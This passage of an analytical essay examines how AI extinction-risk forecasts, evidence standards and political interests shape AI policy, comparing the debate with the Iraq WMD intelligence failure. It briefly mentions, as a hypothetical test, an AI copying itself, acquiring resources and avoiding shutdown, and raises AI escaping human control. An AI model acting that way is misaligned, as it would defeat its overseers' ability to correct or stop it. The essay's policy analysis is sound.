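The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The institute wrote that "few minds were changed", even though it had offered money for persuading others.

In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts whose dates had arrived. The two groups had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but models reached that standard in July 2025. The more accurate forecasters did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. The results give reason to doubt forecasts that assume slow progress. They do not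 show which group is right about extinction, because a forecaster can be right about how capable AI will become and wrong about whether people can control it.

The institute also looked for early events that would change people's minds. In a study published in 2024, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI, whose median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and 11 skeptics, whose median estimate was 0.12 percent. They searched for questions that would have answers by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

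This result is discouraging because these people were trying to find a test they could agree on. It happened partly because they disagreed more about timing than about the eventual danger. When the institute asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the skeptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. Evidence that arrives by 2030 can do little to settle a disagreement about how quickly the world will change. The question they chose is still useful because researchers can investigate it without waiting for a catastrophe. It concerns the property that Uuk and colleagues rated speculative after finding one study on each side.

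### The case against using extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. The second is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, but AI has no comparable theory. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

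A forecaster with a good record might seem to deserve trust anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record on ordinary events cannot reveal whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent. If ε is that minimum, the number of forecasts needed to tell reliably which of them is better grows roughly as

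1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic scoring rule, and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule.

With ε at 0.01, this comes to about a hundred million forecasts under the first rule and a trillion under the second.

These figures are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects them differently. If they answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either rule. That is still far more than any real forecaster answers, so a forecaster who says 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million could still have an excellent record.

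Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect exaggeration. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to guess high. These suspicions are plausible, but they do not show how large the bias is. Narayanan and Kapoor say there are also reasons to expect underestimation but do not discuss them, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should bear the burden of proof.

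Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose, because in other fields trained forecasters have done better than specialists. The institute's 2025 results weaken the case for this preference, since the superforecasters did no better than the experts overall and were further off on at least one important AI milestone.

One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary or would increase the danger. The reader agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought those policies should also help if it is high. This is a good reply because, although Narayanan and Kapoor show that a government should not rely on a particular number, ignoring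 the number does not make the risk zero.

Another reader thought the problem was more basic. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. Forecasters cannot make an equivalent assumption about AI, because developers make their systems more controllable as part of making a useful product. People estimating the probability of extinction may therefore assume a great deal of safety work or very little, and two who both answer "5 percent" may be imagining different futures. Forecasts are more useful if forecasters state what they expect developers and governments to do.

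Narayanan and Kapoor see a role for forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs or its results on realistic tasks. People can check these forecasts and learn whom to trust if the outcomes are clearly defined. But an accurate forecast of a test score may not settle whether future AI could escape human control.

### Acting before there is proof

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a danger that develops quickly may leave them no time to respond. Companies acted early, for example, when they introduced safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

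In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell value evidence but argue that demanding too much of it before regulating can leave some dangers systematically neglected. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research partly to delay regulation. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems, so a government that waits for more evidence may be waiting for what only those companies can supply. Casper and his coauthors propose 15 goals for regulation that would help governments obtain evidence. Uuk and colleagues cite the paper in support of independent risk assessments and incident reporting.

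The history of tobacco shows that a demand for more evidence can be insincere, but not that such demands are usually wrong, because the example comes from an industry whose product turned out to be deadly. In March 2003, France and Germany wanted to give the inspectors in Iraq more time, and they were right. The inspectors were making progress every week. Whether to wait depends on whether more time would produce useful evidence and on what would happen in the meantime. For an AI claim, more time helps if someone is running the necessary tests, and helps much less if the companies alone decide what outsiders see.

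California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice after he vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments should look beyond harms that have already happened and can also use simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies. It points out that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause great harm without watching one explode. But the behavior of a future AI, like nuclear winter, is harder to predict than an explosion.

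The report's practical advice depends less on the comparison. It recommends that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders test models, that employees who report dangers be protected, and that companies report serious incidents. A California law passed in September 2025 adopted some of these recommendations. Such measures cost much less than stopping development, and they would produce some of the missing evidence. The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information they had left out serve a similar purpose.

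Narayanan and Kapoor could accept measures like these, since they favor policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider them inadequate, because they think the decisive evidence will come too late to use. Uuk and colleagues partly agree, and call incident monitoring necessary but insufficient because people might be unable to detect the worst incidents or recover from them. The remaining disagreement is about whether an argument that nobody can fully test justifies a halt. A halt would delay medical and scientific benefits as well as the danger, and if it worked, nobody would learn whether it had been needed.

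Institutions differ in how much priority they give to loss of control. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it among four systemic risks that developers must assess, and South Korea's safety institute includes it in its mandate. CAISI concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, which are easier to measure. Uuk and colleagues warn that regulators who apply one standard of evidence to every risk will prioritize risks with simpler causes, and suggest adjusting the standard for each kind of risk.

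Adjusting the standard would correct a bias, but it would also make it easier to get action on a claim by describing a danger that no one can test. Regulators could limit this problem by adjusting the standard only for claims whose supporters have identified which parts can be tested now and said which results would make them less worried.

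## Whether missing answers make politicization harder to detect and correct

When regulators accept weaker evidence about dangers that nobody can test, people with something to gain can more easily exaggerate or downplay those dangers. Inspectors and satellites eventually exposed some mistaken weapons claims, but the claim that AI could cause human extinction may never be tested that way. Even after a government learns that an assessment was slanted, it can keep the policy it adopted as a result.

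### What an uneventful decade can show

Suppose someone warns that a new kind of AI system could cause a catastrophe. Let p be the probability, at the start, that the warning is true. Let h be the chance that the catastrophe would happen within ten years if the warning is true, given whatever policy governments follow. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the probability that the warning was true becomes

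p(1 − h) / (p(1 − h) + 1 − p)

The fraction is the chance that the warning was true but nothing happened, divided by the chance that nothing happened, whether or not the warning was true.

Suppose an observer's belief starts at 10 percent. If governments did nothing and h was 50 percent, ten quiet years would lower that belief to 5.3 percent. If governments acted and cut h to 1 percent, the same ten years would lower it only to 9.9 percent. Even if each decade were an independent test, the observer would need about 69 quiet decades with h at 1 percent to learn as much as from one with h at 50 percent.

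Someone who exaggerates a danger is therefore least likely to be found out when governments heed the warning, and a forecaster who was right is not vindicated either. Nobody can measure h directly, so those who gave the warning can say that the policy worked, which would make h tiny and leave their credibility almost intact. Critics can say that the policy was useless and that the years without a catastrophe count heavily against the warning.

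### How many claims it takes to expose an exaggerator

Outsiders can also check an assessor's record over many claims. Suppose an assessor always gives a probability of 30 percent, but only 10 percent of the claims come true. Each claim that fails favors the lower rate by 0.9 to 0.7, and each one that comes true favors the assessor's rate by 3 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, the average evidence of exaggeration from one claim is

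0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

Suppose an assessor says 30 percent when the true rate is 10 percent. It would take about 26 resolved claims on average to produce evidence favoring the true rate by 20 to 1, and the claims must be independent. An intelligence agency that makes forecasts about many countries could reach that number in a few years. Exposing the same threefold exaggeration takes far more claims when events are rarer, about 325 if the assessor says 3 percent and the true rate is 1 percent.

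One-off catastrophe claims supply none and, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, a good record on ordinary events is a poor substitute.

Even 26 resolved claims would show only that the assessor's figures were too high. An honest pessimist and a paid alarmist could have identical records, so telling them apart requires looking at how they reached their figures.

### How scholars look for politicization

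Politicization concerns how people make a claim rather than whether it is true, which is the best reason to think that missing answers matter less than these calculations suggest. In FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner distinguishes direct politicization, in which policymakers bully analysts, from indirect politicization, in which they signal what they want to hear and what will happen to people who don't comply.

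Rovner's evidence from Iraq is mostly that the estimates changed without new information to explain the change. Until mid-2002, analysts suspected that Iraq had kept a small quantity of banned weapons but admitted how little they knew. The October Estimate then put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tons, though no earlier estimate had gone above 100. The agencies based the upper figure on the size of the stockpile before the 1991 war. The Estimate was also the first to state definitely that Iraq had biological weapons, which earlier analysts had declined to do without more reliable sources.

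Rovner quotes emails from Tony Blair's staff, who worried that the British dossier on Iraq would look like mere assertion. Daniel Pruce, of the communications office, suggested making more of the fact that "unsupported assertions" came from intelligence. The emails are strong evidence that officials were using the prestige of secret intelligence to cover gaps in the evidence, and they would be just as strong if Iraq had turned out to have the weapons.

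The Carnegie Endowment concluded more cautiously in 2004 that the shift from the earlier estimates to the October one "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, began his study of the failure believing that political pressure explained it, but he changed his mind. He gave his reasons in a 2010 exchange in The New York Review of Books. Foreign intelligence services had reached similar conclusions, even in countries that opposed the war. The parts of the American intelligence community most exposed to pressure had dissented on some points, and analysts had reached most of their conclusions before the pressure mounted. The CIA had also refused to affirm a link between Saddam Hussein and terrorism, although the administration badly wanted one. Jervis asked why an agency that resisted pressure on terrorism would have given in to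 it on weapons.

The journalist Thomas Powers, whose review had prompted Jervis's letter, denied that the foreign services agreed. Germany, for example, had warned the CIA about Curveball. Powers also thought the error was too large, and too useful to the White House, to be an honest mistake. In *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), the political scientist Daniel Nexon challenged Jervis's inference about terrorism. He argued that officials resist where they expect to win, so the CIA could have stood firm on terrorism and yielded on weapons. Nexon is right that the two are compatible, but the theory that pressure shaped the intelligence is harder to test if both resisting and yielding are consistent with it.

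Rovner and Jervis disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both think analysts stopped questioning their views as war approached, which Jervis calls "politicization late in the day". They differ mainly over the summer and autumn of 2002. Rovner thinks pressure shaped the Estimate, and according to the Mershon Center's abstract of his book, the official inquiries were mistaken about what had happened. Jervis thinks the Estimate mostly recorded what analysts already believed. The evidence fits a mixture of the two views, since analysts had long and sincerely believed that Iraq had some weapons, but much of their certainty was new.

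Most of these arguments would work even if we didn't know whether Iraq had the weapons, and so would the Senate's 2008 comparison of speeches with intelligence. The exception is Powers's argument from the size of the error, which nobody can make about an AI warning that is never tested.

The failure to find weapons in Iraq gave governments a reason to hold inquiries, which brought out much of the evidence of politicization. If searchers had found 500 tons of chemical agent, the analysis behind that figure would have been no better, but few people would have asked about it. With AI, evidence of slanted analysis may exist, but no similar embarrassment will prompt anyone to look for it. This may be the most serious way that missing answers make politicization harder to detect.

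### What investigators of AI claims lack

Investigators of the Iraq intelligence could use government archives, and the Estimate contained written dissents. The Senate committee could issue subpoenas. The intelligence community also studied its own failure. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) was the third in a series of reports on the Iraq analysis that the director of central intelligence had commissioned from former senior officers.

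No legislature appears to have published a comparable study of how an AI company wrote its risk assessments. Congress could subpoena the drafts, but companies have no equivalent of the declassification that eventually opens many government files to historians. Staff who disagree with a company's risk report also have no customary place to record a dissent like the Department of Energy's over the aluminum tubes. METR found a difference between the public and private versions of one Anthropic report, but only because Anthropic let it read both.

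Former employees can supply some of the missing evidence, but doing so can cost them money. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn about AI. Laws that protect people who report dangers would help mainly when a company understates a danger, because an employee who thought a company's warning was exaggerated would have no danger to report.

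Governments also withhold evidence that might prove their claims. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to expose another state's violations but fear revealing how they found out. An international organization can help if it is able to examine the intelligence, act on it and keep it secret. According to PoliSciData's summary of the article, when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Supplying intelligence also gave states some leverage over the agency.

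Carnegie and Carson also describe another reason for silence in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. They argue that publicizing violations can weaken a rule, because it shows how many states break it and makes the violators look more threatening to others. Governments that understand this publicize violations selectively, so an accuser's refusal to show evidence is only a weak sign that it has none. But protecting "sources and methods" is also a convenient excuse for withholding evidence. Blair's introduction to the dossier suggested that any gaps were there to protect agents in Iraq, when the underlying intelligence was thin.

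AI companies can use trade secrets as an excuse for not answering questions, much as governments can use the secrecy of intelligence. METR, which evaluates AI models, has a role a little like the IAEA's. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers sharing intelligence with international inspectors risky for both sides but critical to verifying arms control agreements. Sharing secret information lets a trusted body detect slant, but the public still has to rely on that body's conclusions.

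### The argument over motives

People who can't see the records tend to argue about motives instead. In October 2025, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means companies bend the rules, or the agency that enforces them, to their own advantage.

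Sacks repeated the charge after November 30, 2026, when Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks's argument that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that companies making many small custom models cannot. This is a reasonable objection to the plan even if Amodei is sincere, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that people can download and modify.

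In September Sacks had made a different argument, summed up in the headline of *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026): the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. Amodei has since written that Anthropic postponed starting to train its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. A delay costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, though outsiders have only the company's account of it. It also doesn't slow competitors, which is why the companies say they want a law.

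Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious of the companies. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Kayser-Bril (2026), of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that talk of extinction distracts governments from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Tobacco companies asked for more research and the nuclear industry minimized the risk of accidents, but AI executives emphasize a future danger. Kayser-Bril points out that some of these executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 and then did not observe it.

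Kayser-Bril cites a documented tobacco industry meeting at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953. He offers no such record for AI, and thinks executives more likely noticed that the story was working than secretly agreed on it. Sacks thinks AI companies warn of catastrophe to obtain regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks they do it to avoid regulation. Each could be right about some companies, but if the same warnings can serve either purpose, readers can't determine a company's motive from its warnings alone.

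Evidence of capture would have to show influence on the rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined one possible route, written public comments to US agencies, using 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies supplied more research and legal sources. The researchers found little sign that comments alone let companies overwhelm regulators with information. They also cite the point that a rule can match a company's wishes without the company having captured anyone. The study covers citations in public comments, so it can't rule out influence through private meetings or campaign money.

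Alexander's reply to the critics uses much the same tests that Jervis applied to Iraq, though he does not mention Jervis.

| Test | Jervis on Iraq | Alexander on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Do people without the same interest agree? | Foreign services reached similar conclusions, including in countries that opposed the war | Over half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
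| Did the view come before the motive? | Analysts reached most conclusions before the pressure mounted | Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed |
| Did people act against their interests? | The CIA refused to affirm a link between Hussein and terrorism | Researchers gave up valuable shares to speak out |

This evidence makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the danger to sell products. Amodei's 2013 discussion is especially hard to explain that way, because he did not work in the technology industry then. But Alexander goes further and says all the stories about corporate motives are "clearly false". People who believe in a danger can still favor the version of it, or the remedy, that suits their company.

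Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence if they share an assumption. Rovner cites a historian who described British analysts as having "almost an ideological conviction" that every militarist dictator wanted such weapons. They could have believed this without any pressure, but their sincerity did not make the belief more reliable. AI researchers may likewise have learned their worries from one another. Alexander's evidence is therefore much stronger against the charge of bad faith than against the charge of exaggeration.

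### Interests in playing the danger down

Many people gain if the public thinks AI is safe. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, the least worried of the three researchers known as the godfathers of AI, runs a $3 billion AI company. Fortune (August 2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of political groups set up to oppose AI regulation it considered cumbersome. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

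Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the spending analysis in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York and who lost. This spending shows how much some donors cared about regulation, but a donor might oppose a particular bill without doubting that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

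A known interest can be a poor predictor of what someone will say. A year after Brockman helped finance the campaign against regulation, he and Sam Altman published a memo calling for shared limits on how capable AI may become. Anyone who had inferred OpenAI's position from his donation would have been wrong about the memo. He may have changed his mind, or he may prefer limits that OpenAI helps to design.

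After Coxon's resignation, many accounts on X attacked people who warn about AI. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) sorted more than 10,000 posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling safety advocates a cult or linking them to the "woke left". All nine became much more common after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, other industry-linked groups or the White House. Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

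Johnston accepts that safety groups are well funded too and that some of the critics have no known industry ties. The analysis appeared in Model Republic, which is linked to the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies. It began with keyword searches for these attacks, so it can't show what share of all criticism comes from the industry. A sudden increase in attacks after a famous resignation does not prove coordination, since critics had something new to react to.

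Model Republic's later investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, has stronger evidence. It traces tracking links in posts by more than 80 influencers to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays people per click or other action. It identifies at least two dozen campaigns about AI, most of them favorable to the industry and some attacking "AI doomers". Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Urban Legend declined to comment. The links are strong evidence that someone paid for promotion, but in most cases they do not show who the client was.

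The same interest group can exaggerate one danger while playing down another. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes WIRED's reporting that Build American AI also paid influencers to warn about Chinese AI. Opponents of regulation can use that warning to make any American slowdown look dangerous.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that developers and safety organizations use talk of an arms race and of extinction to justify adopting unreliable military AI faster, under looser standards than engineers apply to other dangerous technology. They do not show that everyone who warns of extinction wants weaker military standards, and many want stricter ones. Early nuclear risk analysts proposed explicit limits. Chauncey Starr, for example, suggested that nuclear power should cause at most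 about 100 deaths a year per million people. A limit that society sets before an assessment makes slant easier to see, because the assessor can't quietly change it afterwards. Such limits work best for failures that happen often enough to estimate their rate.

### Who takes a claim back

A claim may stand even after people find out it was slanted. Rovner argues that politicization discourages agencies from reconsidering, because they would have to admit publicly that a bold statement was wrong. He thinks this helps explain why American and British agencies did not revisit their assumptions after the inspectors returned to Iraq.

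Some officials tried to check the claims about Iraq's weapons. Tyler Drumheller, head of the CIA's European division, spent months pursuing information from Iraq's foreign minister. The minister reported through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile biological weapons plants and would need at least 18 to 24 months to build a crude nuclear warhead, even if it could import the material. When one of Drumheller's subordinates asked for a meeting at headquarters to review this, the agency refused, and the subordinate was told, "It's about regime change."

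Answers were becoming available in this case, and officials did not want them. Such resistance can obstruct correction even when answers exist, but missing answers remove the pressure that eventually overcomes it. David Kay admitted error about Iraq after a search, and Carl Sagan admitted error about the Kuwaiti oil fires after they had burned, whereas the accusation about yellow rain remains unresolved and has not been withdrawn. Partial tests can still change minds, as when several forecasters lowered their estimates of biological risk after the Active Site trial.

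A retraction may also come too late to reverse the policy, as Kay's testimony did ten months after the invasion. A ban on training larger models would be easier to undo than a war but harder to undo than a filter on a model. Governments could lift the ban, but they could not recover the lost years of research, and the officials who enforced the ban might want to keep it.

Wrongly dismissing a danger can be worse than wrongly accepting one, because the catastrophe may come before officials correct the mistake. But someone exaggerating a danger would also want governments to accept this argument most of all.

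### Review dates and expiry clauses

Legislators could require a review of an AI restriction on a fixed date, or have the restriction expire unless they vote to renew it. Part of Amodei's plan is somewhat similar, in that developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and each wait would end automatically. Altman and Brockman's proposal sets no end date. AI companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, so a limit would last until they met the standard of proof. If that standard required them to prove that no danger existed, they might never meet it, for much the same reason that Iraq could not prove it had no weapons.

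Setting a renewal date would not do much by itself. In the first calculation, ten quiet years under a protective policy lowered the observer's estimate only from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, so supporters could make nearly the same case for renewal as for the original law, and opponents could repeat their old arguments.

A review would achieve more if it required new evidence. Suppose a test gave a warning sign 80 percent of the time if the claim was true and 20 percent if it was false. A clean result, meaning no warning sign, would lower the observer's belief in the claim from 10 percent to 2.7 percent, and a warning sign would raise it to 31 percent. No test for loss of control has known error rates like these, and Yudkowsky and Soares would reject a clean result anyway. Tests of how well a model can hack, or how much it helps people make biological weapons, could come closer to having known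 error rates.

A serious drawback of expiry clauses is that a law can lapse because legislators are busy or because lobbyists have persuaded enough of them to do nothing. If the warning was true, the danger would then return. Expiry clauses are much better suited to restrictions that matter only for a short time, such as a ban on publishing a particular model that others will soon match, than to protection against an irreversible disaster.

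There is less reason for record-keeping requirements to expire, because they cost little and make later reviews possible. A law could require AI companies to keep the drafts, internal estimates and dissents behind each risk report until the next review, and to show them to an outside body that can protect trade secrets. Reviewers could then check whether a company had overstated or understated a danger, even if no one had tested the danger itself.
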